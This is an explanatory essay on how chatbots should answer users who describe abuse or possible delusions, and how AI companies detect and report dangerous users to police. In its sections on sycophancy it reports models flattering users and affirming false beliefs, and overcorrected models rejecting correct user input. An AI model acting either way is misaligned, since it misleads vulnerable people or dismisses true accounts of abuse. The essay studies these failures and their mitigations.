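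The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States offers live advocates, and a chatbot called Ruth for when none is available. Next Step's *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support* points out that advocates at domestic violence centres follow strict confidentiality rules that don't apply to chatbots. Anna's husband may also be able to read what she types.

#### Putting them together

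A reply to both women might read: "That sounds frightening. Nobody should track your phone without your consent. I can't tell from here whether he's doing that or has some other way of knowing where you go. I'd hold off on deleting anything or confronting him for now. If you can contact a domestic violence advocate from a device he doesn't use, they can help you plan what to do. Are you safe right now, and have you been able to sleep?"

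Anna gets most of what she needs, though not an unqualified "I believe you". The reply gives Beth no new accusation against her husband and suggests no motive for him, but she could take the advice to use another device as confirmation that he is watching her. Removing that advice would make the reply safer for Beth but more dangerous for Anna. Survivors may find it easier than one might expect to accept a reply like this one, in which the chatbot says it can't tell. *From needs assessment to usability testing*, an evaluation of the European support chatbot AinoAid, reports that the chatbot's impartiality was one of its greatest strengths, though users also hoped for more human empathy.

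The chatbot should adjust its reply to what the user writes next. If Anna writes that she has found an unfamiliar app with access to her location, the chatbot should treat tracking as likely. If Beth writes that the device is also putting thoughts into her head, it should treat her health as a much greater concern without ruling out abuse, since people with psychosis can have abusive husbands too.

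### Reducing agreement by instruction

The easiest measure is to change the model's instructions. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements that differed in certainty, point of view and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

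Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher, especially if the statement began with "I am convinced". The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy. The table converts their published estimates into the change in the odds that a reply would get a higher sycophancy score.

| Measure | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% lower |
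| Tell it to turn the statement into a question, then answer that | 62% lower |
| Have a separate model write the question and pass it on | 81% lower |

These reductions are large, but the problem was usually mild, with a median score of 1 out of 15. The test also used single messages written by a model, so it doesn't show what would happen after months of conversation.

If a chatbot rewrites "My husband has put something on my phone" as a question about whether he has, that is reasonable for Beth, but Anna then has to prove something she knows. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting can subtly change what a user meant, and that aggressive measures can make replies evasive or less empathetic. A developer could rewrite only conclusions, such as "he's a narcissist", and leave reported events alone, but Dubois and colleagues did not test this.

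*SWAY* (2026) found that a general instruction not to be sycophantic can backfire. Having the model reason through a counterfactual before answering worked better. In Beth's case, the model could consider what it would advise if her husband had done nothing. It could do the same for Anna without showing her a defence of her husband.

### Training against sycophancy, and overcorrection

Developers can also change the training. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) try to separate cases where a model changes its answer because the user insists from cases where it does so because the user has supplied evidence. They reward resistance to pressure and factual correctness separately, along with three other qualities. On one existing test, this reduced a type of sycophancy by up to 17 points.

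The distinction between insisting and offering evidence is harder to apply to Anna. She is insisting if she writes "I'm telling you, he's tracking me" and offering evidence if she writes that she found the app, but the model has only her word for both. A model that has learned to discount users' claims would discount nearly all the information it has about her husband.

This kind of overcorrection happens in tests on factual questions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and a user then hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models trained with the paper's own method, SMART, still rejected 20 to 35 per cent of these correct suggestions, depending on the model. On two of the three models, the competing methods did worse. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression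 Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the same danger.

These tests have no comparable figure for true accusations. Researchers could get one by giving a model verified accounts of abuse and accounts from people with diagnosed delusions, then counting how often it doubts the first set and endorses the second. A developer that reports only the endorsement rate could improve it by making the model doubt everyone.

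### OpenAI's changes since GPT-5

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had updated its Model Spec, guidelines that now tell a model to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to mental distress, and to support and respect users' real-world relationships. The first rule is sensible when a user believes someone is stealing their thoughts, but a model can't determine whether Beth's belief about her husband is ungrounded. The second rule could harm Anna if a model followed it by trying to save her marriage.

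OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. It reports large improvements, and all the figures in the table come from OpenAI, including the one based on clinicians' ratings.

| What OpenAI compared | Reported result | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at its August 2025 launch with GPT-4o, in mental health emergencies | Over 25% fewer non-ideal replies | OpenAI |
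| Updated GPT-5 with the August version, in real mental health conversations | 65% fewer replies that broke its guidelines | OpenAI's estimate |
| The same two versions, in over 1,000 difficult test conversations | Compliance rose from 27% to 92% | Automated graders |
| Updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, in difficult mental health conversations | 39% fewer undesired replies | Clinicians working with OpenAI |

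According to the automated graders, failures fell by almost nine tenths, from 73 to 8 per cent. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says was worse than the first GPT-5. The two sets of conversations may have differed, but the automated graders were probably more lenient. The clinicians agreed on which replies were desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

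OpenAI's standard safety tests now include conversations in which a user may have isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The company chose difficult cases, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. A test made up of such conversations also can't measure how often the model would treat Anna as ill.

Independent researchers have confirmed part of the improvement. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that it praised users less.

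Long conversations are a harder problem, and after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI listed them among the weaknesses of its safeguards. It has since claimed over 95 per cent reliability in long test conversations, but those tests concerned suicide and self-harm. OpenAI has also introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time, including the risk that a user will harm someone else. These could help with someone like Soelberg, whose individual messages about a printer or a receipt may not have looked dangerous.

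### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth people had liked in it. It did not give safety as the reason.

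The percentage probably understates how popular GPT-4o was. It may cover all of ChatGPT's users, most of whom had no paid subscription and so couldn't have chosen the model. Even 0.1 per cent of several hundred million people is several hundred thousand.

Some of those people objected strongly. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Reddit users were planning protests at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Users had become emotionally attached to the model and had also built creative work and accessibility tools around it, so the protests aren't evidence that they all wanted flattery.

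The protests do show why a company might hesitate to make its chatbots more sceptical. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Anna might welcome a warmer reply if the chatbot had been doubting her, but with Beth, added warmth could bring back some of the agreement OpenAI had been trying to remove. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm agreed more often with false beliefs.

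GPT-4o also remained available to developers through OpenAI's API. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were making their own replacements. Someone who preferred GPT-4o's opinion of an ex-partner could therefore try to recreate the model outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI may not reroute sensitive conversations.

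## What should a company do when it learns that a user is fixated on someone?

A chatbot can only reply to the user, but the company that runs it can also read the user's conversations, close the account and call the police. The company has to judge from text alone whether a man who writes about his ex-girlfriend every night is heartbroken or dangerous, and a mistake either way can hurt someone.

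### From the flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles signs of violence. The procedure has six main steps:

1. Software scans what users write and do, and flags possible violations of OpenAI's rules.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
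3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones.
4. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews its decision.
5. In a small number of cases, staff investigate the risk of real-world harm using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
6. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August 2025 OpenAI had written only that it "may" refer such cases.

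The procedure has no step for telling the person at risk. Apart from the police, OpenAI mentions notifying only the parents of teenage users and, in a planned feature, a "trusted contact" whom an adult user picks in advance. A woman whose ex-boyfriend is planning to kill her would hear about it from the police, if at all. The law is unsettled on whether a company has a duty to warn her.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced an earlier and milder step. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company planned to start introducing these safeguards within weeks.

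This could interrupt someone who keeps returning to a violent plan, but a person can stay fixated for months without planning violence. The reports about Doe described her as psychologically disordered, and Soelberg's posted chats about his mother were about surveillance and poison. Software that looks for intent to hurt someone could miss both cases. OpenAI's rules also cover harassment and intimidation, so the company could have acted on the reports about Doe without first deciding that her ex-boyfriend was violent.

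Anthropic's published standard is broader and vaguer. Its privacy policy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, allows disclosure to the police when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent. The policy permits disclosure but doesn't require it. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) complains that he can't find out who decides, how fast or by what threshold.

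### Doe's ex-boyfriend and Darren Zhou

If Doe's allegations are right, OpenAI had two good opportunities to act against her ex-boyfriend. The first came after the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag in August 2025. According to her lawyers' court filing, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, OpenAI upheld the resulting ban when he appealed, but reversed it the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. Her lawyers argue that this confirmed his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong.

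The reversal may have been reasonable with regard to weapons. Nothing public shows that he was planning a mass attack, and a man who uploads research files about suffocation might set off a weapons detector by accident. But Doe's lawyers also claim that his chat logs named specific targets. If so, a reviewer who read beyond the flagged passages should have noticed those targets. It isn't publicly known how much the employee who restored the account had read.

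OpenAI had a second opportunity in November, when Doe sent it a notice about the stalking. The company promised to act but, by her account, never followed up, Futurism reports. By then OpenAI had the August flag, the man's frantic emails to its staff and a complaint from the woman he was writing about. Any one of these might have looked minor to an employee who didn't know about the other two.

OpenAI handled Darren Zhou's case very differently. Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, had dated a woman for about six months when she left him. He discussed the breakup with ChatGPT, and over about two months his messages turned into plans to rape and kill her. According to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, he described waiting for her with flowers in a gym car park and killing her if she rejected him.

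OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI, which passed his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. Deputies visited the woman to check that she was safe. She told them that Zhou had kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him, and she had saved screenshots. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that detectives compared the anonymous messages she had received with the chats and found details unique to Zhou. She hadn't gone to the police at first because she feared how Zhou would react, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*.

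Police arrested Zhou on 29 May 2026. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge withheld adjudication, which spared him a felony conviction, and gave him eight years' probation. He must wear a GPS monitor for the first two years, attend a programme for domestic abusers, undergo a mental health evaluation and stay away from the woman.

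The case is good evidence that a company can detect a threat and get help to the person at risk. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT reinforced or discouraged Zhou's fixation, because the deputy who examined the records saw only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. We also don't know whether the report prevented a killing. Zhou's lawyer said that Zhou owned no guns, although Zhou had told ChatGPT that he did.

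The report wasn't especially quick, either. Zhou first wrote in March that he intended to kill her, and in one message he said he would do it by the end of the month. According to Colton, OpenAI sent its alert in May. If he also sent that message in March, the deadline had passed weeks before the police heard of it.

Zhou was relatively easy to detect because he told ChatGPT whom he wanted to kill, where and how. Doe's ex-boyfriend made most of his known threats by voicemail and text message, which OpenAI's software couldn't access. Doe could have told the company about them if it had followed up on her notice.

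### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI rarely called the police. That June its software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

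Two weeks later OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to the Canadian government. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Under OpenAI's newer criteria, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and the company would now report the account. She dates the work on these criteria to several months before her letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun to relax its rules before the shooting. The shooting made the internal rule a political issue, and OpenAI promised the government a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

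OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have increased sharply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, puts the earlier number at about 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of over 800. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place, so it is unclear how many of these referrals involved people like Zhou.

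British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and officers had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the complaint alleges the reviewers judged her a credible risk and recommended a referral. The messages aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers or the leaders interpreted them more accurately.

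Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. OpenAI also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT. Mint reports that he uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees know of no violence by him since. Even messages as alarming as his don't reliably predict an attack. Still, OpenAI may have been lucky, and most people would probably want the police to know about him.

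### A million false alarms

Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, some arithmetic shows why the number of reports is a problem.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them intend to harm someone. A detector catches 99 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones. If the company sent every flag straight to the police, they would visit about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

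Human review changes this a great deal. Suppose a first reviewer clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of the real threats. A closer investigation then clears 90 per cent of the remaining false alarms and again misses 10 per cent of the real threats.

| Stage | Real threats left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
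| First human review | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Closer investigation | 802 | 1,000 | 45% |

The police now receive about 1,800 reports, and nearly half concern someone who intends harm. But the company has missed 198 of the 1,000 dangerous users, and its staff have read the private conversations of a million harmless ones.

A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous users. Say the closer investigation keeps 95 per cent of the real threats instead of 90, but clears only 80 per cent of the false alarms. The police would learn of about 45 more dangerous people and visit 1,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 22 for each extra threat. Some people would accept those extra visits to prevent a killing. But the trade-off is hard to see in the overall figures, because 30 per cent of all reports would still be real.

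These rates are invented, and the real ones are probably worse. A false alarm that gets past the first reviewer is likely to be a convincing one, such as a realistic crime story, so the second reviewer may make the same mistake. A detector also checks a user's messages repeatedly, so a harmless person who writes a lot has many chances to set it off.

### Privacy, speech and police visits

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects to lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot writes and making a company monitor what its users write. If chatbot companies had to report suspicious text, he argues, the same rule would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents stored online. He would rather have companies publish their criteria for disclosures to the police and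 the yearly totals. His argument is stronger against a law requiring companies to search for threats than against one covering threats they have already found. OpenAI was already scanning Van Rootselaar's messages, and its staff had read them.

Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* calls for enforceable reporting rules. It notes that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat, whereas AI companies choose their own thresholds and face no consequences when they get them wrong. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be low, since OpenAI's reviewers have only a transcript to judge from, while a doctor has usually met the patient.

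OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. The report would meet part of Geist's demand, particularly if it showed how many people's chats staff had read and what the police found when they followed up on referrals.

Fear of being reported may also stop people from writing things that are harmless or that they need to discuss. A woman may want to tell a chatbot that she wishes her violent husband were dead, or a man may want to talk about thoughts of his ex-girlfriend that frighten him. If they expect a visit from the police, they may keep quiet, and then the chatbot can't suggest a helpline or a doctor. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

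Several people whom Anthropic reported in 2026 said they hadn't meant what they wrote. A Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office said she used the chatbot as a diary. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. A San Francisco man who threatened to kill Anthropic's chief executive said he was joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026), a South Korean man who threatened to bomb the company's headquarters said he was angry at Claude's answers. Police searched his flat, found no explosives and decided he posed no danger.

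A person with a real plan might also claim to be joking, and Anthropic couldn't have known whether it was a joke. But the company was the target in two of the three cases, so they may reveal little about how it would treat a threat against somebody's ex-girlfriend. In San Francisco it called the police on a Tuesday about a message from the previous Friday, and four days is a long delay if a threat is imminent.

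A police visit can do harm. One reason OpenAI gives for restraint is that officers turning up unannounced can distress a young person and their family. In the United States, police have killed people during welfare checks. A visit might also confirm the belief of someone with a persecutory delusion. If police had come to Soelberg's door because OpenAI had read his chats, he would have learned that someone really was reading them. But the officers could also have spoken to his mother alone. Where a mental health crisis team is available, sending it with the police or instead of them would reduce the danger, at least when the user has made no specific threat.

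### Complaints from people who aren't users

OpenAI's April policy describes how the company's systems find dangerous users, but doesn't mention complaints from the people those users threaten. Such complaints are likely to be much better leads than automated flags. In the calculation above, one flag in 1,000 pointed to a dangerous person. Even if nine out of ten complaints were false or mistaken, a complaint would still be 100 times more likely than a flag to be right.

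A company can also check a complaint against the user's chat history, but its chatbot can't check a user's accusation that way. Doe had a copy of a report about her, and OpenAI could have searched her ex-boyfriend's account for it. Finding it would have shown that ChatGPT wrote the report and what he had asked for. Staff wouldn't have needed to decide who was to blame for the breakup, because sending a fake psychological assessment to someone's family and clients is harassment either way.

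Abusers would try to use the same complaint channel. A husband who tracks his wife's phone could tell OpenAI that she is delusional and harassing him, hoping to cut her off from advice or find out what she has written. A company therefore shouldn't close an account based on a complaint alone, and it should never show the complainant the user's chats without a court order.

Instead of banning the user, a company could stop its chatbot from writing anything further about the complainant and delete the stored memory notes about her, after saving a copy as evidence. The user could still get help with other things, such as his taxes. This would answer some of the free-speech objections, and it might provoke him less than losing an account he depends on. A banned user may also open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did, or move to another company's chatbot that has no record of him. If the user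 has made a credible threat, the company should tell the police as well as restricting the account.

A company will find it harder to decide when to warn the person at risk directly. It often knows only a first name, and a mistaken warning would terrify someone for no reason. The police are usually better placed to find her and judge the danger, as they did with Zhou's ex-girlfriend. These problems mostly disappear when she has already written to the company. OpenAI had Doe's contact details, and she already knew that her ex-boyfriend was dangerous. Without telling him that she had complained, OpenAI could have told her whether it had restricted his account, so that she could plan for his reaction.
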